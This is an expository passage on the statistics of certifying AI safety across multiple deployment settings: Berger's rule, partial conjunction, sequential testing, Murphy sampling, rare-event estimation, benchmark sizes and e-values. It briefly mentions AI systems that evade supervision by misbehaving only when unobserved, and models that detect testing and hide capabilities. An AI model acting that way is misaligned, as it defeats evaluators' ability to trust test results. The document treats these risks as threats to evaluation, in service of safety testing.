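With exactly 299 clean tests in every setting, Berger's rule lets the developer certify that all ten are safe, which implies that setting 3 is safe. Yet neither Bonferroni nor Holm would allow the developer to name setting 3, or any other. Under Berger's rule, the developer commits in advance to naming all ten or none, so a mistake is possible only if every unsafe setting passes. Bonferroni and Holm need a correction because they let the developer name some settings when others do not pass. A developer who tries the all-or-none rule first and falls back on Holm's procedure may have more than a 5% chance of naming an unsafe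 setting. With two settings and an unfavourable dependence between them, that chance can reach 7.5%.

### Counting the safe settings

A third kind of claim gives the number of safe settings without identifying them, such as "at least nine of the ten settings are safe". Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed tests for this kind of claim in 2008, under the name *partial conjunction*. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) explains that they were motivated by brain imaging, where researchers wanted to find places in the brain active in at least u of several mental tasks.

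To claim that at least u of K settings are safe, the tester ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. The logic resembles Berger's proof. If fewer than u settings are safe, the u − 1 best results may all come from safe settings, so only the remaining results count as evidence for one more. The simplest version uses Bonferroni's correction and makes the claim if

(K − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎ ≤ α,

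where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest p-value. For u = K the multiplier is 1 and the test is Berger's. For u = 1 it is K, the full correction.

To see why the multiplier is 2 for nine out of ten, suppose that only eight settings are safe. Nine can pass only if one of the two unsafe settings passes. At a level of 2.5% each, the total chance is at most 5%. In the running example, the tester needs the following clean records:

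| Claim, chosen in advance | Level for each setting | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are safe | 5% | 299 in all ten |
| At least nine are safe | 2.5% | 368 in any nine |
| At least eight are safe | 1.67% | 408 in any eight |
| At least five are safe | 0.83% | 477 in any five |
| At least one is safe | 0.5% | 528 in any one |

Some claims need fewer tests if the settings are independent. If at least two settings are unsafe, the chance that both pass all 150 of their independent tests is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So 150 clean tests in each of the ten settings support the claim that at least nine are safe. But if the two unsafe settings always fail together, that limit rises to 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%.

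*Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) simulates this problem for genetics. Five studies each tested the same 10,000 genetic variants, and the aim was to find variants linked to a disease in at least two studies. Real studies of this kind often share participants, so their results can be correlated. When the simulated correlation was moderate or large, three methods that assume independence exceeded their permitted 20% rate of false findings, while the Bonferroni version stayed within it. AI settings that share a model, prompts and a judge are also unlikely to be independent, which favours the Bonferroni version even though it is slower.

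A tester who has not chosen u in advance can test "at least one", then "at least two", and so on, stopping at the first claim that fails. Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, proves that the last number accepted needs no further correction. If exactly k settings are safe, the final count can be too high only if the tester wrongly accepted "at least k + 1", which has probability at most α. With the Bonferroni version, the count equals the number of settings that Holm's procedure would name, so the tester can name them without lowering the count.

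A count can help a developer decide whether a system is worth further work. It is less useful for deciding whether to release the system, because a school or a bank cannot tell from the count whether its own setting is the unsafe one.

### How power falls as settings are added

Berger's rule controls false certification without any correction, but it makes correct certification less likely. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.2% in all ten settings, so that each has a 55% chance of a clean record over 299 tests. If the settings are independent, the chance that all ten have clean records is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, so the developer would almost always fail to certify a safe assistant. Halving the failure rate to 0.1% raises the chance of certification only to 5%.

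The developer can raise the power by running more tests and allowing a few failures. To pass all ten settings with a probability of 90%, the assistant must pass each one with a probability of 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%. Each row below gives the smallest number of tests at which a setting at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time, with the power for a true rate of 0.2%:

| Tests per setting | Failures allowed | Passes one setting | Passes all ten |
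|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 0.25% |
| 773 | 3 | 92.9% | 48% |
| 1,182 | 6 | 98.9% | 89.8% |
| 1,312 | 7 | 99.4% | 94.6% |

The design that allows six failures just misses the target, so the developer needs 1,312 tests per setting. The total is 13,120, more than four times the 2,990 tests in ten records with no failures. The power depends little on whether the settings are independent, because each has a 0.56% chance of not passing, and the chance that at least one does not pass is therefore at most 5.6% under any dependence between them.

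The larger design also comes closer to the 5% false-certification rate that the developer was willing to accept. With nine settings at 0.2% and one at the limit, the rule requiring ten clean records falsely certifies the system 0.02% of the time, while the design with 1,312 tests does so 4.7% of the time. The clean-record rule falls so far below the maximum because the safe settings often block the certificate.

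The number of tests needed per setting rises slowly as settings are added. For 90% power, a single setting needs 773 tests, ten need 1,312 each and a hundred need 1,693 each. The total still grows, to 169,300 tests for a hundred settings. These figures assume that the tester fixes the sample sizes beforehand. Later work examined how far adaptive testing can reduce them.

### Generic drugs and required endpoints

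The best-known use of Berger's rule is in approving generic drugs. A generic is *bioequivalent* to the original if the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent. Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the ratio of the average amounts absorbed must lie between 80% and 125%. This composite claim has two parts, that the ratio is above 80% and that it is below 125%. The standard method tests each part at the 5% level and requires both to pass. In 1996, Berger and Hsu explained this method as an intersection-union test in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*.

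Researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and check that all of it lies between the two limits. They use 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because the interval leaves out 5% on each side, and each side is a separate test at the 5% level. The ordinary two-sided t-test splits its 5% into 2.5% for each direction. *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes, derives its version of the t-test as a union-intersection test, which rejects if either one-sided test does.

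Clinical trials with several outcomes, or *endpoints*, involve the same choice. Regulators have long expected trials in Alzheimer's dementia to show a benefit in both mental performance and daily functioning. If a drug must succeed on both, each can be tested at the 5% level, but if success on either is enough, the tests need a correction. Requiring success on both reduces power here too. With an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, the chance of success on both is 64%.

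### The dispute over more powerful tests

In *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means* (1988), Berger found tests with the same 5% level as the usual rule but higher power for every safe system. Under these tests, a system can lose its certificate when a result improves, so Lehmann's theorem does not rule them out.

With two independent settings, each has a normally distributed score that is zero when the estimate equals the limit and rises with the evidence for safety. The usual rule certifies the system if both scores exceed 1.645. A setting whose true value is at the limit has a 5% chance of scoring that high. Berger divided the positive scores into ten bands, so that such a setting has a 5% chance of scoring in each one. The top band starts at 1.645, the next runs from 1.28 to 1.645, and the lowest runs from 0 to 0.13. His test certifies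 the system if both scores fall in the same band.

The new test's level is still 5%, because if the first setting is exactly at the limit, its score has a 5% chance of landing in the same band as the second setting's score, whichever band that is. If both settings are at the limit, the usual rule certifies with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. The new test certifies when both scores land in the same one of ten bands, so its probability is 2.5%. Two settings very slightly inside the limit are therefore about ten times as likely to be certified by the new test as by the usual rule.

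The drawback is that the test certifies two settings that both score 0.1, although such scores are almost no evidence of safety. It also certifies two settings that both score 1.5, but does not certify them if one improves to 3. Berger described a second, even more powerful test that can certify a system even when every estimate is on the unsafe side of the limit. He admitted that this was counterintuitive and that such tests might be mainly of theoretical interest. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, later built a more powerful test without the earlier restrictions on how the measurements vary together.

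Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, rejected the whole programme. They argued that a test should show whether the data support the claim significantly better than its opposite, and that scores near zero cannot show this. They added that the new tests gain power by certifying more often everywhere, including when the claim is false. The error rate stays below 5%, but for every unsafe system it is higher than under the usual rule. The same objection had come up over bioequivalence, where Berger and Hsu had proposed a test more powerful than the official one. The statistician Donald Schuirmann called tests of this type unacceptable because they could approve a drug however widely its measurements varied. To address low power, Perlman and Wu proposed collecting more observations.

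Part of this dispute goes back to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. Fisher wanted tests to measure the evidence in hand, while Neyman judged a rule by how often it errs in repeated use. Fisher thought Neyman's view suited factories that accept or reject batches of material. Issuing a safety certificate is more like that task than like making a scientific discovery, so Berger's side has a better case in certification than in science. But a regulator would struggle to defend a rule that rejects a system because its results in one setting were too good.

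The gain also matters little in the running example. For ten independent settings right at the limit, Berger's first test raises the chance of certification from about one in ten trillion to one in a trillion. For settings well inside the limit, the usual rule already certifies most of the time if there are enough tests, so there is little room to improve.

### Borrowing from other settings

More observations are not always available. A *basket trial* gives one drug to patients who have different cancers with the same mutation, and some of these cancers are so rare that only a few patients can take part. In such cases statisticians often use a *hierarchical model*. They treat the true rates in the groups as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution from all the data. This moves each group's estimate towards the average, and it moves the estimates further when the groups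 look more alike.

The same idea could reduce the number of AI safety tests. Suppose nine settings have good records, and the statistical model turns those records into a prior belief about the tenth equivalent to 199 clean tests. After 100 clean tests in the tenth setting itself, the model gives a 95% probability that the setting's failure rate is below 1%. The tester needs 100 clean tests instead of 299. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, this raises the tenth setting's chance of passing from 55% to 82%.

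But the model's 95% differs from the guarantee the developer asked for. It is correct on average if the tenth setting is drawn from the same distribution as the others. If the tenth setting is an exception with a failure rate exactly at the limit, it gets through 100 tests without a failure 37% of the time, more than seven times the permitted chance of error. At twice the limit, it still passes 13% of the time.

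The pull towards the average can also outweigh failures that the tester has seen. Suppose one of the first 20 tests in the tenth setting fails, a rate of 5%. Combining this result with the same prior belief gives an estimated failure rate of 2 in 220, or 0.9%, which is just below the limit. The nine good settings have masked the bad one, much as they did when the developer certified only the average.

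The drug vemurafenib is a well-known example from cancer research of similar groups responding differently. It blocks a mutated protein called BRAF, and it shrinks many melanomas that carry the mutation but few colorectal tumours that carry the same one. A model that borrowed heavily from the melanoma results would have overestimated the drug's effect in colorectal cancer.

Hierarchical models partly protect against this. If one group's results differ sharply from the rest, the estimated spread between groups grows, and the model pulls each group's estimate less strongly toward the average. Some designs also allow for a chance that any given group is unlike the others. Both safeguards depend on data from the unusual group, but the tester borrows from other groups because that data is scarce. Ten settings also provide little evidence about how often exceptions occur.

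A tester could instead tighten the model's threshold until a setting at the limit passes at most 5% of the time, whatever the results elsewhere. This restores the original guarantee for that setting but saves almost no tests, because the other nine settings provide no information about one that may differ from them in any way. The reduction in testing therefore depends on assuming that the settings are alike, although the composite claim is needed because one may differ.

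## 1993 to 2018: how many tests a certificate needs

The fixed design for ten settings takes 13,120 tests when the limit is 1%. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of one failure in a million would take about 130 million tests. Aircraft computers and driverless cars have to meet far lower limits, and between 1993 and 2016 researchers calculated that testing alone could not show that they do. In 2018 another group worked out how many tests a tester can save by choosing each one based on the results so far.

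### Limits too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A computer exactly at that limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but they thought that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. A certificate at the 5% level takes about three times as long as the average wait, because ln 20 is 3.0.

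Developers had hoped to avoid this wait with *reliability growth models*. To use one, developers test a program until it fails, repair the fault, and repeat. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program is after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second needs that chance to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the fitted curve, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to get there, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

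Slow systems are an exception. If a computer receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same limit is 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much, because slow systems usually need more time for each input and someone has to check whether each answer is right. Language models can answer many test prompts at once, so checking their answers often takes more effort than running the tests.

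Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of another thousand are therefore even. To have even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours, the observer must first see 10⁹ failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation requirement was excessive. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

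They also explained that repairs bring smaller and smaller gains because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. After 40 failures, one command and control system had been tested for 22 times as long as the estimated mean time to its next failure. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

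In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock based the limit for driverless cars on human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that showing with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. This follows from the clean-record rule, which divides 3.0 by the limit. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten million miles without a death prove little, because cars exactly at the limit would manage that 90% of the time.

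Kalra and Paddock's estimates range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the type of harm and what the developer wants to show. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars go on sale.

### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers can shorten the tests by using what they already know about the system. Littlewood and Strigini included this knowledge in their formula and found that it had to be very strong. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without a failure, must already believe almost the same thing before testing. In the simplest version of their model, the thousand hours of testing raise the observer's expected median time to failure from 999,000 hours to 1,000,000.

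Prior knowledge is also hard to put into numbers. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers can defend all of those probabilities. Researchers in software reliability later developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the engineer states only one or two beliefs and the statistician assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

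Suppose an engineer is 70% sure, before any tests, that the failure rate in a setting is at most 0.2%. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 0.2% with probability 70% and exactly at the 1% limit with probability 30%. Each clean test multiplies the odds of safety by 0.998/0.99, so after n clean tests the odds are at least

(0.7/0.3) × (0.998/0.99)ⁿ.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 261 clean tests. An engineer who starts 90% sure needs 93, and one who starts 50% sure needs 366, more than the 299 that the clean-record rule requires.

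As with the hierarchical model, this 95% is a degree of belief, and its reliability depends on the engineer's initial figure. A setting exactly at the limit would pass 93 tests without a failure 39% of the time. A regulator can at least see the engineer's figure and dispute it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and argued that good design practice and formal proof mainly support a different belief, that the software contains no relevant fault. An engineer who is 90% sure of this can be at least 90% sure that the program will never fail, however long it runs. No feasible test could show that for a fleet in service for decades. But the belief does not make very low limits on the failure rate testable. Raising the engineer's confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour from 90% to 95% could still take 750 million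 hours without a failure. Few engineers would claim that a language model has even a small chance of being free of relevant faults.

Littlewood and Strigini denied that their 1993 paper had proposed a fixed boundary beyond which nobody could certify software. Other writers had credited it with one, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The boundary depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Faster computers had already moved it by making long simulated tests affordable. With enough simulated tests, a bigger doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

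### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Another way to deal with low limits is to estimate the probability of failure without waiting for failures to turn up at random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the task as estimating how likely a language model is to fail, given an exact distribution of inputs and an exact test for failure, even when that probability is far below one in the number of samples. Random sampling cannot do this, because a million samples will almost always contain no failures whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

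*Importance sampling* is a standard method for estimating the rate of rare failures. Suppose that one prompt in a million belongs to a certain family, and that the model fails on half the prompts in that family and on no others. The failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a tester who samples at random sees on average one failure in two million prompts. A tester who knows about the family can instead draw half of all test prompts from it, and about a quarter of the tests then fail. This tester draws prompts from the family 500,000 times as often as they normally occur, so dividing a quarter by 500,000 recovers the true rate. A few hundred tests are enough to estimate it this way.

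The weakness is that the tester has to find the family. If the tester misses a second family, the estimate leaves out its failures and comes out too low, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified as safe.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. The method scores how close the model comes to the unwanted output. It estimates how often inputs reach a first score level, then how often those inputs also reach the second, and so on. If a tenth of the remaining inputs pass each of eight levels, the overall probability is 10⁻⁸, but each step needs only enough samples to estimate a probability of one in ten. The paper considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a new way to evaluate such estimates, because underestimates can hide a real failure and overestimates can waste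 an auditor's effort.

Both papers study whether one particular token, a word or part of a word, becomes the model's top prediction for what comes next. A harmful answer usually contains many tokens, and a judge has to decide whether it is harmful. Also, no one can write down the distribution of real users' prompts. These methods are therefore better suited to finding and comparing rare failures than to certifying a limit on how often they happen. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for AI safety research, lists the problem as open. It is concerned about a system that tries to evade human supervision and misbehaves only in the rare cases where supervisors will not notice.

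### The cost of certifying and the cost of refuting

At a limit of 1%, sampling is feasible, and the tester can try to minimize the number of tests. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) studies a tester who samples from several random sources, choosing the next source after each result, and must decide whether the lowest average is above or below a threshold. One of its examples is a factory that wants to certify every machine in a batch. If the sources are settings and each average is the share of uses that go well, the lowest average belongs to the setting with the highest failure rate, and the tester must decide whether that rate is below the limit.

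The answer depends on how different two failure rates look in the data. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for failure rates p and q is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In Wald's test, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average amount that each test result adds to the natural logarithm of the evidence against q when the true rate is p and the tester bets on p. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. When the true rate p is 0.2% and the limit q is 1%, it is 0.0048.

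Since the evidence has to reach 1/α, its logarithm has to reach ln(1/α). Kaufmann and colleagues proved that no method of choosing tests can do much better than this, but the cost of a verdict depends on which verdict is true. If at least one setting is above its limit, refuting the claim of safety takes about

ln(1/α) / kl(p_worst, ε)

tests, where p_worst is the failure rate in the worst setting. If all k settings are safe, certifying them takes about

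ln(1/α) / kl(p₁, ε) + … + ln(1/α) / kl(pₖ, ε).

Certification needs the whole sum because each setting requires its own tests. Suppose one assistant is safe in every setting, and a second is identical except that its failure rate in setting 7 is at the limit. A tester who usually certifies the first and hardly ever certifies the second must be able to tell them apart, and only tests in setting 7 can do that. The same holds for every other setting. Refuting safety takes fewer tests, because a single unsafe setting makes the composite claim false.

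The table shows how many tests one setting needs when the limit is 1% and α is 5%:

| True failure rate | Verdict | Tests, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | within the limit | 298 |
| 0.1% | within the limit | 445 |
| 0.2% | within the limit | 622 |
| 0.5% | within the limit | 1,940 |
| 0.9% | within the limit | 57,300 |
| 2% | above the limit | 765 |
| 5% | above the limit | 73 |

The first row reproduces the clean-record rule, because kl(0, ε) equals −ln(1 − ε). In the running example, it takes about 73 tests to detect an assistant that fails 5% of the time in one setting. Certifying an assistant that fails 0.2% of the time in each of the ten settings takes about 6,200 tests, compared with 13,120 under the fixed design.

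The formula also explains the longest test distances for driverless cars. A car that causes no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that its death rate is within the limit, but a car with a death rate 20% below the limit needs about 13 billion.

These figures are leading terms, which become accurate as α approaches zero. For a tester who limits both kinds of wrong verdict to 5%, the exact lower bound uses 2.65 where the formula has 3.0. Any plan with those error rates must therefore average at least 64 tests to refute and 5,500 to certify, however it picks the next test. The figure of 73 also leaves out the tests needed to find the bad setting. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that even the best plan has to try every setting a certain number of times, unless the tester favours some settings from the start.

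Practical methods need more tests because they have to work without knowing the failure rates. If the developer correctly guesses the rate of 0.2%, Wald's test averages 623 tests per setting, which is close to the leading term. The stopping rule that Kaufmann and colleagues analysed needs no such guess, but its threshold is much higher. At α = 5%, it would need about 3,800 tests to pass a setting with a 0.2% failure rate, or 38,000 for all ten settings, almost three times as many as the fixed design. The rule never gave a wrong verdict in their experiments, which they took as a sign that their thresholds were too cautious. At a level of 5%, their result is more useful as a benchmark for other plans than as a plan to follow.

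Their stopping rule follows Berger in testing every setting at the full level α to issue a certificate. To raise an alarm, it follows Roy and divides α among the settings and groups of settings that could trigger one.

### Choosing the next setting

If the system has the same failure rate in all ten settings, it is best to split the tests equally, and there is little to gain from choosing where to test. Suppose instead that it fails 0.2% of the time in nine settings and 0.7% in the tenth. All ten rates are within the limit, but the tenth setting needs about 5,900 tests and the other nine need 5,600 in total. The tester should run slightly more than half of the tests in the tenth setting, but doesn't know beforehand which setting that is. If the tenth rate is above the limit, nearly all the tests should go to that setting.

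*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, is good at finding a bad setting. The tester keeps a probability distribution for each setting's failure rate and updates it after every result. Before each test, the tester draws one rate at random from each distribution and picks the setting with the highest draw. As results accumulate, the tester picks the worst setting for nearly every test. This is ideal if that setting is unsafe. If all ten settings are safe, however, the tester keeps testing the worst one long after it has enough results to be certified, while the other nine still need tests.

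The *lower-confidence-bound rule* has the opposite fault. The original version samples the source whose average could plausibly be lowest. For failure rates, the tester instead samples the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. All ten bounds then pass below the limit at about the same time, which certifies the system with the fewest tests. But if the tenth setting fails 5% of the time, its bound stays high, and the tester still returns to any safe setting whose bound is higher. By the leading terms, the nine safe settings would receive about 200 tests in total while the tenth received the 73 needed to show that it is unsafe.

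Kaufmann and colleagues proved that each rule is optimal in one case and wasteful in the other. The tester cannot choose between them in advance, because that would require knowing whether the system is safe. Their own method, *Murphy sampling*, takes its name from Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. It changes Thompson sampling in one respect:

1. Draw a possible failure rate for every setting from the current distributions.
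2. If all the rates are below the limit, throw the whole set away and draw again.
3. When a set contains at least one rate above the limit, test the setting with the highest rate in it.

The tester therefore always assumes that some setting is unsafe and asks which one it is most likely to be. If the tenth setting is unsafe, its test results soon show it. Almost every set of draws then includes a rate above the limit, so the tester rarely discards a set, and the method works like Thompson sampling.

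If all ten settings are safe, the assumption is false, and the setting that fits it best is the one whose record rules out danger least firmly. Testing that setting strengthens its record until another becomes the best candidate. The probability that a setting is unsafe shrinks roughly as

e^(−n × kl(p, ε)),

where n is the number of tests that it has had. Murphy sampling keeps these probabilities roughly level, so each setting's share of the tests becomes proportional to 1/kl(p, ε), as the lower bound requires.

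Kaufmann and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data with bell-shaped noise. In the first experiment, some of the ten sources were below the threshold, and Murphy sampling reached a decision sooner than the lower-confidence-bound rule under each of three stopping rules. In the second, all five sources were above the threshold. Murphy sampling and the lower-confidence-bound rule performed about equally well there, and Thompson sampling took far longer.

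Only the stopping rule protects against false certification. A tester can choose where to test next using Murphy sampling, a manager's advice or a hunch, as long as the evidence within each setting stays valid when it is checked repeatedly. A poor choice wastes tests but does not raise the error rate. This applies only to settings already listed, and searching for others requires different methods.

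### What current AI evaluations can support

Most sets of test prompts for AI safety are large enough to certify one setting at a failure-rate limit of 1% but too small for ten. Kaur reviewed eight sets and found that seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify one setting when no test fails. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. Divided evenly among ten settings, that is 52 each, and a setting with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass all 52 tests 59% of the time. The largest of the eight, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, would provide 210 questions per setting, and such a setting would pass all 210 tests 12% of the time. The subset has 300 questions in each of its seven categories, just above the requirement, but they are multiple-choice questions that test what a model knows about safety.

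All eight sets are too small to detect rarer harms reliably. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Kaur calculates that if a given failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure cannot double the odds that a model fails at half that rate rather than at the full rate. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that laboratories stop building bigger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

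Comparing two models takes more tests than certifying one, so a set of prompts can be large enough to certify a model at 1% but too small to reliably show that it is safer than the last one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. A tester using AdvBench would detect this improvement 23% of the time, and none of the eight sets would give a tester more than a 60% chance of detecting it.

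Kaur also compares a record without failures to a record with one. At a failure rate of 1%, with 520 prompts, both records are evidence of safety, and the clean one carries 1.4 times as much. A model at 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected, and the ordinary 5% rule certifies a setting with one failure in 473 tests. For rare harms, such as when the question is whether the rate is 0.01% or half that, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence of danger as a clean record carries of safety.

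Skilled attackers may reduce the number of tests needed. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 0.1%. An unsafe model would pass two independent campaigns only 1% of the time, well below the permitted 5%, while an acceptable model would pass both 81% of the time. The number of settings matters here too. If a developer required two such campaigns in each of ten settings, an acceptable model would pass them all only 12% of the time.

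Two failed campaigns show that the model is probably not one that these attackers can usually break. To turn this into a certificate, the developer has to know the campaign's success rate against an unsafe model, the 90%, and can measure it only by running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never publish the result. The measurement also misleads if the model under test detects that it is being tested and hides what it can do. If a campaign breaks unsafe and acceptable models equally often, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe, however high its success rate.

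Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, apply the older statistical methods to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Their null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above a threshold rate. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and show that Wald's test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The reduction is similar in the running example, where a fixed test needs 913 trials to certify a setting at 0.2% with at least 95% probability, and Wald's test with both error rates at 5% averages roughly 580.

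For testing several capabilities at once, they propose the Bonferroni correction and a less strict one due to R. J. Simes. Whether a developer needs either correction depends on the claim. To claim that a model lacks all ten capabilities on a list, the developer can use Berger's rule and run each test at the full 5% level. Bonferroni's correction would raise the requirement from 299 clean trials per capability to 528. If a model succeeds at each task 0.2% of the time and the results are independent, this lowers the chance of ten clean records from 0.25% to 0.003%. The correction therefore reduces the tests' power without adding any protection that the claim requires.

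Bonferroni's correction suits a developer who wants to report which capabilities are absent when the model may have some of the others. Simes's test, in its basic form, supports only the weaker claim that at least one capability is absent, because the hypothesis it tests is that the model has every capability on the list. Statisticians can build procedures from it that identify individual missing capabilities, but neither these nor Bonferroni's correction is needed to claim that all ten are absent. Both kinds of correction are more useful to an auditor who presumes that the model is harmless and tests ten capabilities to find one that it has.

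## 2019 to 2025: evidence that stays valid whenever it is read

Berger's rule works with any valid test in each setting, including one that the tester can check after every result. Wald's test can be checked this way, but the tester has to pick one failure rate to bet on before starting. From about 2019, statisticians developed a general theory of such tests. It lets testers change their bets as they learn, choose the next setting based on earlier results, and stop whenever they like. The theory also covers how to combine the evidence from ten settings, where two natural methods can certify an unsafe system.

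### E-values and e-processes

An *e-value* for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet against the hypothesis, so a large e-value is strong evidence that the hypothesis is false. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, because a higher probability would push the expected value above 1. In general, if the null hypothesis is true, a tester who rejects it when the e-value is at least 1/α does so with probability at most α.

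The 299 tests give a simple e-value for the hypothesis that a setting is unsafe. It equals 1/0.99²⁹⁹, or 20.2, if every test passes, and 0 if any test fails. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the tests all pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, so the e-value has an expected value of 1.

This e-value is meant for a single look at the results, after a planned number of tests. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every *stopping time*, meaning any moment the tester could choose based only on the results so far. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. Ramdas and Wang wrote in 2025 that the terms e-value and e-process were about five years old, although such quantities had appeared in statistics for most of a century.

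The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 5%. Converting a p-value into an e-value loses evidence. One formula that Vovk and Wang discuss turns a p-value p into the e-value 1/(2√p). A p-value of 5% then becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a clean record would need 735 tests instead of 299 to give an e-value of 20. Testers who want e-values do better to build them directly from the results.

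### Building the evidence by betting

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a general way to do this, which Cho, Gan and Kallus (2024), in *Peeking with PEAK*, describe and adapt. Let X be 1 if a test ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. Before each test the tester chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − ε), using past data only. After the test, the tester multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(ε − X).

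A clean result multiplies the evidence by 1 + λε, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − ε). The maximum stake keeps the evidence from going below zero. If the true failure rate is p, the expected multiplier is

1 + λ(ε − p),

which is exactly 1 at the limit and at most 1 above it. The evidence therefore cannot grow on average in an unsafe setting, whatever stakes the tester chooses.

Wald's test and the clean record both use a constant stake. A bet on a failure rate q corresponds to λ = (ε − q)/(ε(1 − ε)). For a limit of 1%, this gives:

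| Method | Stake λ | Effect of a clean result | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record (bet on 0%) | 1.010 | × 1.0101 | × 0 |
| Wald's test, betting on 0.2% | 0.808 | × 1.0081 | × 0.2 |
| Wald's test, betting on 0.5% | 0.505 | × 1.0051 | × 0.5 |

The stake can also change from one test to the next. Robbins's mixture, which spreads the starting dollar evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1%, is equivalent to a changing stake. It starts as a bet on a failure rate of 0.5%, the average of those rates, and after 449 clean tests it is a bet on about 0.21%. A tester can get a similar effect by estimating the failure rate from the results so far and betting on that estimate.

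The tester must set the stake before seeing the result. A tester who could set it afterwards would stake the maximum on every clean result and nothing on every failure. The evidence would then never fall, and in any setting it would reach 20 after the 299th clean result, however many failures there were.

The formula also works if X can take any value from 0 to 1. A judge might score each response by how much harm it does, and the tester could certify that the average score is below ε. Wald's test would need a model of how the scores are distributed, while the betting test assumes only that, in an unsafe setting, the expected score of the next response is at least ε given everything that has happened so far.

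### Certifying ten settings at different times

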